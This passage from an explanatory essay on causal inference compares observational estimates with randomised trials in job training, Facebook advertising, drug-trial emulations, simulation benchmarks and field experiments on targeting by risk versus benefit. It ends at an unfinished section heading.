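Trimming made the methods' estimates much more similar. They were roughly right with the CPS group but appeared to be wrong with the PSID group. In the PSID comparison, trimming also lowered the trial's own estimate from $1,794 to $306, because it now described only the 80 trained men who resembled people in that survey. With only 80 pairs of men, the difference between the methods' estimates and $306 could be due to chance.

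One way for an analyst without a trial to judge which of these results to believe is a placebo test, which estimates the treatment's effect on something it can't have changed. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, before the training started. The trial data gave an effect close to zero, as they should. With either survey group, every method gave a large negative effect, and trimming made these false effects more consistent but didn't remove them.

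This failure does not prove that the main estimates were wrong. To run the test, Imbens and Xu had to stop adjusting for 1975 earnings and employment, which the main analysis adjusts for and which may have been the confounders that mattered. But because the test did not support unconfoundedness, an analyst would have had little reason to trust the CPS estimates that happened to be right. The women's data had a similar problem. With the PSID group, many methods came close to the trial's estimate, though with large margins of error, but they also produced an estimated "effect" of training on how many children the women already had in 1975.

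Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of how the size of a lottery prize affects later earnings among players in Massachusetts. Chance largely determines who wins what, and the researchers had six years of earlier earnings for each player. The study easily passes its placebo tests.

Estimates of who benefits most were worse than estimates of the average. A causal forest fitted to the trial data estimated effects between −$236 and $3,817 for different kinds of trained men. When Imbens and Xu used the full CPS group instead of the trial's controls, the range was −$5,667 to $7,102, and the estimated effect was negative for more than a quarter of the men. The estimated average effect was still almost right. After trimming, the range narrowed to between −$2,877 and $5,758, and the estimates roughly followed those from the trial. A job centre that used the untrimmed estimates to choose trainees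 might have turned away many men the programme would have helped.

### Advertising on Facebook

The job training studies had at most about ten characteristics per person and a few hundred trainees. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether far more data would solve the problem, using 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, each with at least a million users in the group eligible to see the ad. The data included more than 5,000 characteristics per user, such as age, number of friends, interests, recent clicks, earlier dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own prediction of whether the user would respond to the ad. The paper followed a 2019 comparison, which covered 15 Facebook trials and used older methods and fewer characteristics.

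In each experiment, Facebook randomly divides the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Users in the control group never see the ad. If the ad wins the automatic auction for a space on their screen, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. Users in the test group see the ad only if they visit Facebook, the ad wins an auction and they scroll far enough to reach it. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad.

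Because not everyone in the test group saw the ad, the trial's estimate uses random assignment as an instrumental variable. To imitate an advertiser who hadn't run an experiment, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who didn't. These users differ a lot, because people who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online, and because Facebook tries to show ads to people likely to respond.

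The results measure lift, the increase in purchases (or other responses) due to the ad, as a percentage of what the people who saw it would have done anyway. When the ad's effect is small, even a very good adjustment may leave a large error in the estimated lift. Suppose 1.20% of the people who see an ad would have bought the product without it, and the ad raises this to 1.26%, a lift of 5%. Of the people who don't see the ad, 0.50% buy. A raw comparison of 1.26% with 0.50% gives a lift of 152%. If an adjustment removes 90% of the gap between 0.50% and 1.20%, the comparison rate rises to 1.13%, but the estimated lift is still about 12%, more than twice the true figure.

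Gordon and colleagues used a form of matching and double machine learning. The matching method groups users by their predicted chance of seeing the ad and compares those who did and didn't see it within each group. Both methods used predictions from deep neural networks. Most experiments measured several responses, which gave 1,673 effects to estimate, and the researchers trained about 10,000 networks.

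| Median across campaigns | Early steps, such as viewing a page | Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | Final steps, such as buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift in the trials | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Lift by double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Lift by matching | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Error of double machine learning, in percentage points | 115 | 103 | 57 |

The median error is larger than the gap between the median lifts because some estimates were too low and partly offset the high ones in the comparison of medians. For about three quarters of the effects, the difference between double machine learning and the trial was too large to be explained by chance. Adjustment did help, as double machine learning was closer to the trial than the raw comparison in about four cases out of five, and it removed at least half of the raw error in more than half of them. But an advertiser who budgeted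 for a lift of 24% when the true lift was 5% would overspend badly.

### Missing data or a poor model

Gordon and colleagues believe the errors come more from the data than from the models. Whether someone sees an ad depends on a series of separate auctions, each with its own competing bids and a fresh prediction of how the user will respond. The researchers had data on most characteristics from before the campaign, and on Facebook's prediction from the user's first auction. To model who saw the ad, they would have needed to know whether it took part in each auction, won, and then appeared on the screen. Facebook runs billions of auctions a day and doesn't keep all of this information. The networks were already very flexible, and advertisers usually have much poorer data than Gordon and colleagues did.

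A little direct evidence supports this view. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system that recorded every bid, then recovered the result of a trial from those records. The study also used a different method, so it doesn't isolate the value of the data.

Some of the errors look more like estimation problems. Among middle-step effects where the trial lift was around 56%, a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were about −100% or lower, which would mean the ads had put off nearly everyone who would otherwise have responded. Confounding is an unlikely explanation, because it usually makes ads look too good. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may sometimes have been too noisy. They also chose the networks' settings on a random subset of the experiments and reused them for the rest, so better tuning might have helped in some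 cases.

Both methods did better in some conditions:

- Campaigns aimed at new customers had smaller relative errors than those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.
- Errors were smaller when few people would have responded without the ad, probably because there was then less confounding to remove.
- Errors were also smaller when more of the test group had not seen the ad, which left more people to compare with.

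Even in these conditions, the average error was still high. Nor could an advertiser have picked out the good estimates by looking for accurate predictions, since there was no steady relationship between how well the outcome network predicted new cases and how close the estimated effect came to the trial's. (A later method learns from many past advertising trials how to correct such estimates.)

### Drug trials and insurance records

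Results in medicine have been better, at least for well-chosen questions. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded mainly by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tests whether analyses of insurance records would have led to the same conclusions as drug trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) covers 32 trials. For each one, the researchers turned the trial's eligibility criteria, drug comparison and outcome definitions into rules for searching the records. They then found patients who were starting one of the two drugs and matched them on more than 100 characteristics. Where a trial had used a placebo, they usually substituted a drug that should have no effect on the outcome.

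This comparison is quite different from LaLonde's. Everyone in it had just started a drug for a similar condition, whereas most of the men in the national surveys he used had never needed a training programme. The researchers also chose trials they thought the records could reproduce, and registered each plan before they looked at how outcomes differed between the drugs.

Most of the results are hazard ratios, which compare how fast events such as heart attacks occur in two groups. A ratio of 0.80 means a 20% lower rate with the new drug. Adjustment sometimes made a large difference. In the LEADER trial of a diabetes drug, the ratio was 0.87. The unadjusted records gave 0.57, greatly exaggerating the benefit, and the adjusted records gave 0.82.

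Wang and Schneeweiss divided the trials into 16 that they could emulate closely with the records and 16 that they could not. A trial fell into the second group if, for instance, treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record drugs, or if patients had to stop their usual medicine.

| | Close emulations | Loose emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial results and database results | 0.93 | 0.53 |
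| Database estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 88% | 69% |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance, fully or in part | 94% | 56% |

The researchers devised this division after the fact, which made it easier for failures to end up in the loose group. A wider set of studies gives the division some support. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, applied similar criteria to 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.83 for the 62 close emulations and 0.58 overall.

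A loose emulation can disagree with a trial because the two measure different effects or because the emulation is confounded. In the IMPACT trial of a treatment for lung disease, the ratio was 0.85, but in the records it was 1.13, so the treatment seemed to do harm. The trial had required patients to stop their existing maintenance drugs when it assigned them a new treatment, which doctors don't normally do, and stopping can itself cause flare-ups. The two ratios therefore measured partly different effects. In SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug, the ratio was 1.00, compared with 0.81 in the records. The emulation used a much cheaper kind of drug in place of the placebo, and Wang and Schneeweiss had expected confounding because insurance claims contain little information about how well off patients are.

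Design differences clearly matter, but nobody can yet use them to predict reliably, before the trial's result is known, which emulations will fail. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, an exploratory analysis of 29 of the emulations, attributed a substantial part of the disagreement to treatment that began in hospital, the stopping of existing drugs, and effects that took a long time to appear. In the review of 106 pairs, however, a model with the best-performing features explained only about 10% of the variation.

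When a trial and an observational estimate disagree, the trial's result may be the inaccurate one. EINSTEIN-PE and EINSTEIN-DVT tested the same anticoagulant with nearly identical designs, the first in patients with clots in the lungs and the second in patients with clots in the deep veins. The trials gave ratios of 1.12 and 0.68, while the estimates from the records were 0.67 and 0.75. The records agree with EINSTEIN-DVT but not with EINSTEIN-PE, whose result also differs considerably from that of EINSTEIN-DVT.

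Agreement with a trial can also be weak evidence if the trial's estimate is imprecise. PRONOUNCE, a prostate cancer drug trial that stopped early, had a ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 2.79). The estimate from the records was 1.35, which counts as agreement, but so would any estimate within that interval, from a 41% reduction in risk to almost a tripling.

### Forecasts of trials still under way

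Researchers who know a trial's result can adjust their analysis, even unintentionally, until it matches, and can leave mismatches unpublished. In the review of 106 pairs, every emulation came after its trial's results, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. The review also cites earlier work in which observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment across 16 comparisons. Most of those earlier studies, however, had not tried to imitate a trial.

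RCT-DUPLICATE therefore also forecast the results of seven trials that were still running. According to slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), six forecasts can now be checked, and in four the difference from the trial was small enough to be due to chance. One of those four was for PRONOUNCE, where almost any forecast would have met that standard. The most impressive forecast was for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets for people with diabetes. The unadjusted ratio in the records was 0.54, the adjusted ratio was 0.85, and the trial's result was 0.86.

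The two predictions that failed were for GRADE and COBRRA-VTE. In GRADE, another diabetes trial, the records showed no difference between the treatments (a ratio of 1.01), while the trial found a ratio of 0.79. The researchers had already rated this emulation as loose, but they had rated the emulation of COBRRA-VTE, a trial of anticoagulants, as close. For COBRRA-VTE, the records gave a ratio of 0.67 and the trial 0.44, so the prediction had the right direction but seriously understated the difference.

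### From one comparison to the next question

A single clear failure shows that a method can't be relied on in general, but a success is much weaker evidence because the error depends on who gets the treatment, why they get it and what the records contain, all of which change from one question to the next. In LaLonde's data, the same methods applied to the same trained men came close to the trial result when the comparison group was drawn from one survey, but not when it was drawn from the other. A match can also be a coincidence. Wang and Schneeweiss point out that confounding, chance and differences in design may cancel out in one study, and there is no reason to expect them to do so again.

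The success rate is also uncertain. The 88% for close emulations is 14 out of 16, so even if future questions were drawn at random from the same pool, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. They are not drawn at random, because researchers can make these comparisons only where someone has run a trial, and RCT-DUPLICATE further selected trials that suited insurance records. People most need observational estimates where trials are impossible, and whatever makes a trial impossible may also affect who gets the treatment.

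Observational estimates can agree with trials on average even when many of them are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. That agreement can mislead a doctor choosing a drug, who has to rely on one estimate. In the review of 106 pairs, database estimates were on average only 3% below the trials' (a ratio of 0.97), yet about four in ten differed from their trial by 20% or more. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which analysed 29 reviews of drug studies, found a median ratio of 0.92 but "extreme" differences in 43% of comparisons.

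Wang and Schneeweiss have proposed using a benchmark to correct later estimates, rather than treating it as a guarantee that they will be accurate. Researchers first imitate a completed trial and measure the error. They then use the same records and methods for a related question that has no trial, such as the same drug in a new group of patients. They correct the new estimate by assuming that its error will be similar. The webinar slides label this an "Untestable assumption!", and researchers also check how different the error would have to be to change the conclusion.

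The researchers tried this on two trials whose results they already knew, SUSTAIN 6, which tested semaglutide injections, and PIONEER 6, which tested semaglutide tablets. In one analysis, the benefit estimated from the records was slightly too high for the injections, so the correction lowered the estimated benefit of the tablets. That estimate was already too low, so the correction moved it further from the trial result. When the researchers balanced the patients by weighting instead of matching, the estimate for the injections understated the benefit instead. All these errors were small, but both trials tested the same drug for the same outcome in the same type of patient, and most new questions differ more from their benchmark.

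## Simulated data: whether predictive accuracy can select a causal model

Simulations, unlike most comparisons with trials, can show whether a wrong estimate comes from a hidden confounder or a poor model. Researchers write a program that generates both potential outcomes for each simulated person, with and without treatment. The program then assigns treatment and reveals to the analyst only the outcome under the assigned treatment. Because the researchers know every true effect, they can check whether the model that predicts outcomes best also estimates effects best.

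### Scoring estimates of individual effects

The usual score is the root mean squared error of the estimated conditional effect. Researchers call it PEHE, for "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects", although a lower score is better. If τ(x) is the true average effect among people with characteristics x, and t(x) is a model's estimate of it, the score over n people is

PEHE = √[(1/n) Σ (t(xᵢ) − τ(xᵢ))²].

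In the worked example, tutoring adds 20 points for weak pupils and 10 for strong ones. A model that estimates 15 points for everyone has a PEHE of 5. A model that estimates +50 for weak pupils and −20 for strong ones also gets the average effect right, but its PEHE is 30.

Nobody can compute this score on real data, because it requires the true effects. An analyst can compute the error in predicted outcomes on held-out cases. With unconfoundedness and overlap, a model that predicted both potential outcomes perfectly would also get every effect right. But real models make mistakes, and the effect estimate depends on how the mistakes in the two predictions combine. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) gives an algebraic example, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose weak pupils pass 60% of the time with tutoring and 40% without it, a true effect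 of 20 points. One model predicts 63% and 37%, and another predicts 65% and 45%. The first is closer on both outcomes but estimates the effect at 26 points, while the second gets the correct 20.

### The 2016 competition

Papers that introduce a new method usually compare it with only two or three others, which the inventors know less well than their own. Researchers therefore ran a competition for the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference in which the people who made the data did not enter methods of their own. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) reports the results for 30 methods.

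The organisers took 58 characteristics from 4,802 real records in a study of pregnant women and their children, then simulated a treatment and an outcome. They varied features such as how curved the relationships were, how many people got the treatment, and how much its effect differed between people. They generated 100 datasets from each of 77 combinations of these settings, or 7,700 in all. Entrants either analysed 20 datasets themselves or submitted a program for the organisers to run on all 7,700. The main task was to estimate the treatment's average effect on the people who got it.

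The four submitted programs that did especially well all used flexible models of how the outcome depended on people's characteristics. One of them, BART, adds up many small decision trees and doesn't model who gets the treatment. Another, calCause, used cross-validation to choose between two kinds of model by how well they predicted the outcomes of untreated people. Programs that were flexible only in modelling who got the treatment did less well. So in this competition, good outcome prediction was associated with good estimates of the average effect.

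BART's 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time. When the organisers added a correction that also used a model of who got the treatment, coverage rose to nearly 95%, but the intervals were about 50% longer. An analyst also could not have judged from a dataset how well a given method would do on it, because the features an analyst could observe rarely explained more than 10% of the variation in a method's error.

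The organisers made unconfoundedness true in every dataset and told the entrants so. They also ensured overlap for everyone who was treated. Dealing with a hidden confounder takes knowledge of the subject, and no such knowledge exists for an invented treatment. The competition therefore tested how well entrants could estimate effects that were already identified. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) removed a confounder from simulated records and found that most models' errors rose markedly.

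### Choosing among models of individual effects

An analyst estimating individual effects may have dozens of candidate models to choose from. Researchers have devised substitutes for PEHE that compare models using only observable data. For example, if a lottery gives half the weak pupils a tutor, the analyst can assign +2 to each tutored pupil who passes, −2 to each untutored pupil who passes, and 0 to each pupil who fails. If 60% of tutored pupils and 40% of untutored pupils pass, the mean is ½ × 60% × 2 − ½ × 40% × 2 = 20 percentage points, which is the true average effect for these pupils. The assigned values are very poor estimates for single pupils but right on average, so the analyst can score a model by how close its estimates come to them in held-out data. Without a lottery, the analyst has to weight the results using propensity scores.

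Another substitute, the R score, uses the residuals from double machine learning. It multiplies a candidate's estimated effect for each person by the treatment residual and measures how closely the product matches the outcome residual.

Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues compared such scores with plain outcome error in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects* (2018). They ran 16 simulations 100 times each. Eight had random treatment, and the other eight used the same outcome functions with non-random treatment. For each score, they recorded the true squared error of the effect estimates from the model it selected. The table shows two of the eight pairs.

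| How the analyst chose the model | Pair 1, random treatment | Pair 1, non-random treatment | Pair 2, random treatment | Pair 2, non-random treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.718 | 4.143 | 2.223 | 61.830 |
| By lowest outcome error | 0.808 | 0.797 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| By lowest R score | 0.035 | 0.149 | 0.017 | 1.986 |

Choosing models by outcome error beat choosing at random in all 16 simulations, so predictive accuracy helped select a causal model. The R score did better than outcome error in 10 of the 16, sometimes by a factor of more than 20. But it did better in only four of the eight simulations with non-random treatment, and in another of those eight it chose models with about 100 times the error of those chosen by outcome error. Schuler and colleagues recommended the R score as the most consistent metric.

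Curth and van der Schaar tested two possible reasons why outcome error sometimes picks the wrong model, and neither accounted for the results. The first is that outcome error can't score models that estimate effects directly, without predicting outcomes. When the researchers kept only models that predict outcomes, the best substitute scores still picked ones with better effect estimates, though these were worse at predicting outcomes. This happened even when treatment was random. The second is that treated and untreated people differ, so a model may be tested mostly on people unlike those it needs to predict for. Reweighting the held-out cases to correct for these differences changed nothing.

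Some of the substitutes score candidates by training a new effect model on the held-out data and treating its estimates as the truth. Curth and van der Schaar found that these scores tend to rank candidates higher if they are built in the same way as the new model. They call this congeniality bias. For example, a score based on linear regression tended to give higher ranks to candidates based on linear regression. No score was best in all their simulations.

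A larger study contradicts Schuler and colleagues on the R score. Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, tested 34 substitutes on 78 datasets, with 415 candidate models for each dataset. On the 75 datasets from the 2016 competition's simulations, the R score chose models whose squared error was on average 400% above that of the best candidate. The figure was 56% for several other scores, including the T score, which uses the difference between the predictions of two outcome models, one trained on treated people and one on untreated. Mahajan and colleagues tuned the models behind each score with an automated search, which they think explains why simple scores did better than in earlier work. They did not test plain outcome error. The T score's success suggests that accurate outcome models can be useful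 for building a score, even though outcome error is an unreliable way to choose between causal models.

The choice of causal procedure can matter more than the quality of the predictor. Jung and colleagues used one strong predictor, a pretrained network called TabPFN-v3.5, in three procedures. On data from the 2016 competition, the squared errors were similar, at 1.11, 1.17 and 1.25. On simulated data modelled on LaLonde's job training study with the PSID comparison group, one procedure had about a tenth of the error of the other two. It also modelled who got the treatment and used this to correct the outcome predictions. But the ranking changed again in placebo tests on three real trials, where the true effect was zero. The simplest procedure did best in these tests. It fits one outcome model and compares its predictions with and without treatment.

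Analysts can also combine the estimates of many models instead of selecting one model. Han and Wu (2022), in *Ensemble Method for Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects*, did this on 43 benchmark datasets, and the combination outperformed selection almost every time. Their method is for data from randomised experiments.

For deciding whom to treat, *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) advises discarding models that predict very badly, then choosing the one whose recommendations lead to the best estimated outcomes. In 14 of the 16 cases that Schuler and colleagues simulated, however, choosing by the R score led to decisions at least as good as choosing by a standard estimate of those outcomes. They suggest that the estimate is too coarse for selecting a model because it reduces each predicted effect to a yes or no. The estimate was still a fair guide to how well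 the chosen policy would do.

### A model that points to the wrong levers

Many firms use a predictive model without estimating any effect, and then ask which features drove its predictions. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues at Microsoft used 10,000 simulated customers of a subscription business to show what can go wrong. They trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict who would renew. They then used SHAP to divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it.

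The three most important features were the customer's discount, advertising spending on the customer, and the number of bugs the customer reported. In the simulation, advertising and bug reports had no effect on renewal, and discounts had the opposite effect to the one the model implied.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the predictive model | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
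| Advertising | None | Positive | Finds no evidence of an effect, correctly |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Strongly negative, which is wrong |
| Reporting bugs | None | Positive | Can't correct the error |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Misses part of the effect if it adjusts for later contact with the customer |
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive, about right | Not needed |

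The firm spent more on advertising to customers who used the product a lot or had recently received an upgrade, and both factors made renewal more likely. Advertising spend therefore summarised two real causes in one number, which is useful to a model that penalises complexity. The records included both causes, so double machine learning could adjust for them.

In the simulated data, salespeople gave the largest discounts to customers who seemed to need the product least. Customers who needed the product more reported more bugs and renewed more often. That need was not recorded, so double machine learning wrongly estimated that discounts make customers less likely to renew. The error was hard to detect from the data because discounts were fairly independent of the other recorded features. An analyst would have had to ask the sales team how it set discounts.

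Sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which also encourage renewal, so adjusting for those interactions hides part of the calls' effect. Dillon and colleagues advise that adjusting is generally safer when in doubt, because it tends to hide real effects, while failing to adjust tends to produce false ones. The smoking and birthweight case is an exception, because adjusting there can make smoking look protective.

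The predictive model estimated the economy's effect correctly because, in the simulation, the economy varied independently of everything else about the customer, as a randomised treatment would. The model as a whole was also well suited to its original purpose, forecasting revenue.

### The designer's influence on the winner

The main objection to these simulations is that whoever writes the program influences which method wins. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, tested this on IHDP, a popular benchmark that combines real records of 747 premature infants with simulated outcomes. Neural networks that predict outcomes with and without treatment usually beat causal forests there by a wide margin. In the simulation, the outcome without treatment follows an exponential curve and the outcome with treatment follows a straight line. The effect, the difference between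 them, is therefore as complicated as the outcomes, so a method that estimates the effect directly has no advantage.

Curth and van der Schaar added the untreated outcome function to the treated one, which made the treatment effect linear. This one change reversed almost all the rankings, and causal forests did best. A researcher could defend either version, since a treatment may have a simple effect on a complicated outcome in some diseases but not in others.

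How researchers average the results can also change which method ranks best. Across the benchmark's 100 simulated datasets, the standard deviation of the true effects ranges from 0.04 to 51.51, so a plain average of the errors mostly reflects the few datasets with very large variation, where the forests did worst.

The 2016 competition reduced this problem by using many settings and separating the organisers from the entrants, but its data still came from formulas the organisers chose. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, instead used real outcomes from 12 randomised trial datasets. They drew 43,200 samples from these datasets in ways that made treatment non-random, trained 16 kinds of model on the samples, and scored the models against the full trials.

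The scoring relies on some algebra. The squared error of a model's effects is

E[(τ − t)²] = E[τ²] + E[t²] − 2E[τt].

The term E[τ²] is unknown but the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest, which Yu and Sun call Q, can be estimated from a trial, and a lower Q is better. A model that predicts no effect for anyone has a Q of 0. In the school, the model that estimates 15 points for everyone has a Q of 225 − 450 = −225, which is better than 0. The model that estimates +50 and −20 has a Q of 1,450 − 800 = 650, so it is worse than assuming that tutoring does nothing, even though its average estimate is right.

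By this measure, 62% of the estimates were worse than predicting zero for everyone. Where at least one model beat zero, 80% were still worse than predicting the same effect for everyone. Zero is hard to beat when true effects are small, so these figures partly reflect the trials Yu and Sun chose. They also chose how to make treatment non-random in the samples, and doctors or teachers might select people for treatment in ways that are easier or harder to correct for.

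## Field experiments: treating those at highest risk or those who benefit most

Yu and Sun's results suggest that estimates of individual effects are often worse than having no estimates. Predictions of outcomes are much easier to check, and organisations commonly treat the people with the highest predicted risk. Randomised experiments can compare this practice with treating the people with the highest estimated benefit.

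### When a forecast is enough

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued that economists had neglected decisions that need only a forecast. They compared two decisions about rain. A policymaker who faces a drought and is thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another, who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, needs to know only how likely rain is.

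Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff in two ways:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct payoff from the action, with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella's direct payoff depends on whether it rains, so estimating this term requires a forecast. The second term is the action's effect on the outcome, ∂Y/∂X₀, multiplied by how much the outcome matters. This term is zero for the umbrella, because umbrellas don't affect the rain. For the rain dance, the first term is zero, because dancing is worth nothing here unless it brings rain.

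Suppose carrying an umbrella reduces your comfort by 1 unit and staying dry in the rain is worth 5 units. If the chance of rain is r, the expected gain from carrying the umbrella is 5r − 1, so it is worth carrying when r is above 20%. You can make this decision from the chance of rain, without estimating an effect.

The main real example in the paper is hip and knee replacement for Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The operation improves the rest of a patient's life, but recovery takes months, so it does little for someone who dies within the year. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on 65,395 operations and tested it on 32,695 others. Overall, about 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but in the riskiest tenth 24% did. They then simulated giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients of average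 risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit, but it would also make about 38,500 patients wait who would have survived.

Even this case needs some causal assumptions. Surgery itself can kill, so Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month. Their rule would also be wrong if the riskiest patients benefited unusually from surgery while they were alive. They found no sign of this, since the number of doctor's visits for joint pain, physiotherapy sessions and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted mortality.

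Their other examples include choosing which restaurants to inspect and which arrested people to detain before trial. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) later calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each one brought large benefits at no net cost. They took this as a reason to develop and test more such algorithms, but not necessarily to expand the use of these.

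Tutoring, discounts and reminders are worth paying for only if they change what people do. Anyone who ranks people by risk for such treatments is assuming that those at higher risk gain more, which is sometimes true. For example, if a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, a 20% risk falls by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk falls by 1, so ranking patients by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit.

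### Scoring a rule on a finished trial

In most of the relevant experiments, researchers randomised the treatment, not the rule for choosing whom to treat. They can still estimate what a rule would have achieved. Suppose a college sends reminders to a random half of its 1,000 students, and a proposed rule would have sent them to a particular 500. By chance, about 250 of those 500 got a reminder, and about 250 of the other 500 did not. If 45% of the first group and 35% of the second did what the college wanted, the rule would have produced a rate of about 40% across all 1,000 students.

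One trial can score any number of rules this way, as long as the researchers score each rule on held-out people.

### Customers who are about to leave

To keep customers, companies usually send offers to those most likely to leave. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used two field experiments to test whether these are the right customers to target. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*).

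Ascarza used the companies' past data to estimate which customers responded most to the offers. Choosing customers by estimated response reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with choosing them by risk. In some cases, sending offers to the riskiest customers made more of them leave. The companies did not try the two rules side by side. Grewal explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison comes from simulations using data from both experiments.

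In another experiment, described in *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations*, a company tried to retain customers by encouraging them to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of the control group. The campaign may have made customers less reluctant to change plans in general, and may have made those already thinking of leaving more aware of how they had used the service.

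Contacting high-risk customers can still persuade some of them to stay. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications company called a random subset of customers who were likely to leave. The calls lowered their chance of leaving by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. This comparison covers only high-risk customers, so it doesn't show whether calls to other customers would have helped more.

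Even a perfect ranking of customers by how much an offer affects their chance of leaving may not maximize profit, because customers differ in how much they spend and how much an offer to them costs. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta (2020) instead ranked customers by the offer's estimated effect on profit. In two field experiments, campaigns based on this ranking were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

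### Reminders to renew financial aid

American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural science organisation ideas42 ran trials of reminders with more than 53,000 community college students. Everyone got the college's usual emails. The treatment group also got extra emails and text messages, some of which told students that they had not yet renewed and where to find help. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 (6.4 percentage points) and from 38% to 50% in 2018 (12.1 points).

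Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the 2017 data to ask which students the college should remind if it could remind only half of them.

| Who gets a reminder first | Share of the full benefit from reminding half the students |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Students picked at random | Half |
| Students with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
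| Students with the largest effects according to a simple model based on their predicted chance of applying | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students least likely to apply worked much worse than sending them to students picked at random, even though the students least likely to apply had the most room to improve. Athey and colleagues found no evidence of negative effects in any group, so the reminders don't appear to have discouraged these students. A text message seems to do little for someone far from applying and more for someone who needs only a small push. For example, students who had dropped out by the time of the reminders responded less than those still enrolled.

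The opposite rule, which starts with the students most likely to apply, did well, and it beat the causal forest when most students got a reminder. Before the trial, a college could have reasonably argued for either order.

The best rule in the table combines a prediction with a little causal information. Athey and colleagues predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder. They then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying (the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying) by the same factor, which they estimated from the trial. If the factor were 1.3, a reminder would raise a 5% chance to 6.4%, a 50% chance to 56.5% and a 90% chance to 92.1%. The gain is largest for students whose chances are neither very low nor very high, so the rule puts them first.

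Athey and colleagues evaluated these rules on trial data and did not test them on new students. Reminders are also cheap enough that a college could send them to everybody. Which students get priority matters more when the treatment is scarce, such as an hour with an adviser.

### The poorest households or those a transfer helps most

Anti-poverty programmes usually try to reach the poorest people, which is a form of ranking by risk. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) compared this with ranking households by how much a cash transfer would help them. They studied a randomised trial across 653 villages in Kenya, in which the charity GiveDirectly made one-time payments of about $1,000 to eligible rural households. They had survey data on almost 5,000 households and estimated effects on consumption, food security, income and assets. They had set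 out the tests in advance in a 2017 analysis plan, *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*.

They concluded that choosing households only by deprivation is unattractive here unless the planner has extremely redistributive preferences. As an invented example, suppose a transfer would raise a very poor household's yearly consumption by $50 and a slightly less poor household's by $150. A planner who wants to do the most good should choose the poorer household only if an extra dollar is worth more than three times as much to it as to the other household.

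Data can't settle how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer household. Ranking households by deprivation alone amounts to assuming that the difference is very large or that the poorest also gain the most. In a 2022 version of the paper, Haushofer and colleagues warned that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion, so the result depends partly on how well the models estimate both need and benefit.

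### Blood pressure and health insurance

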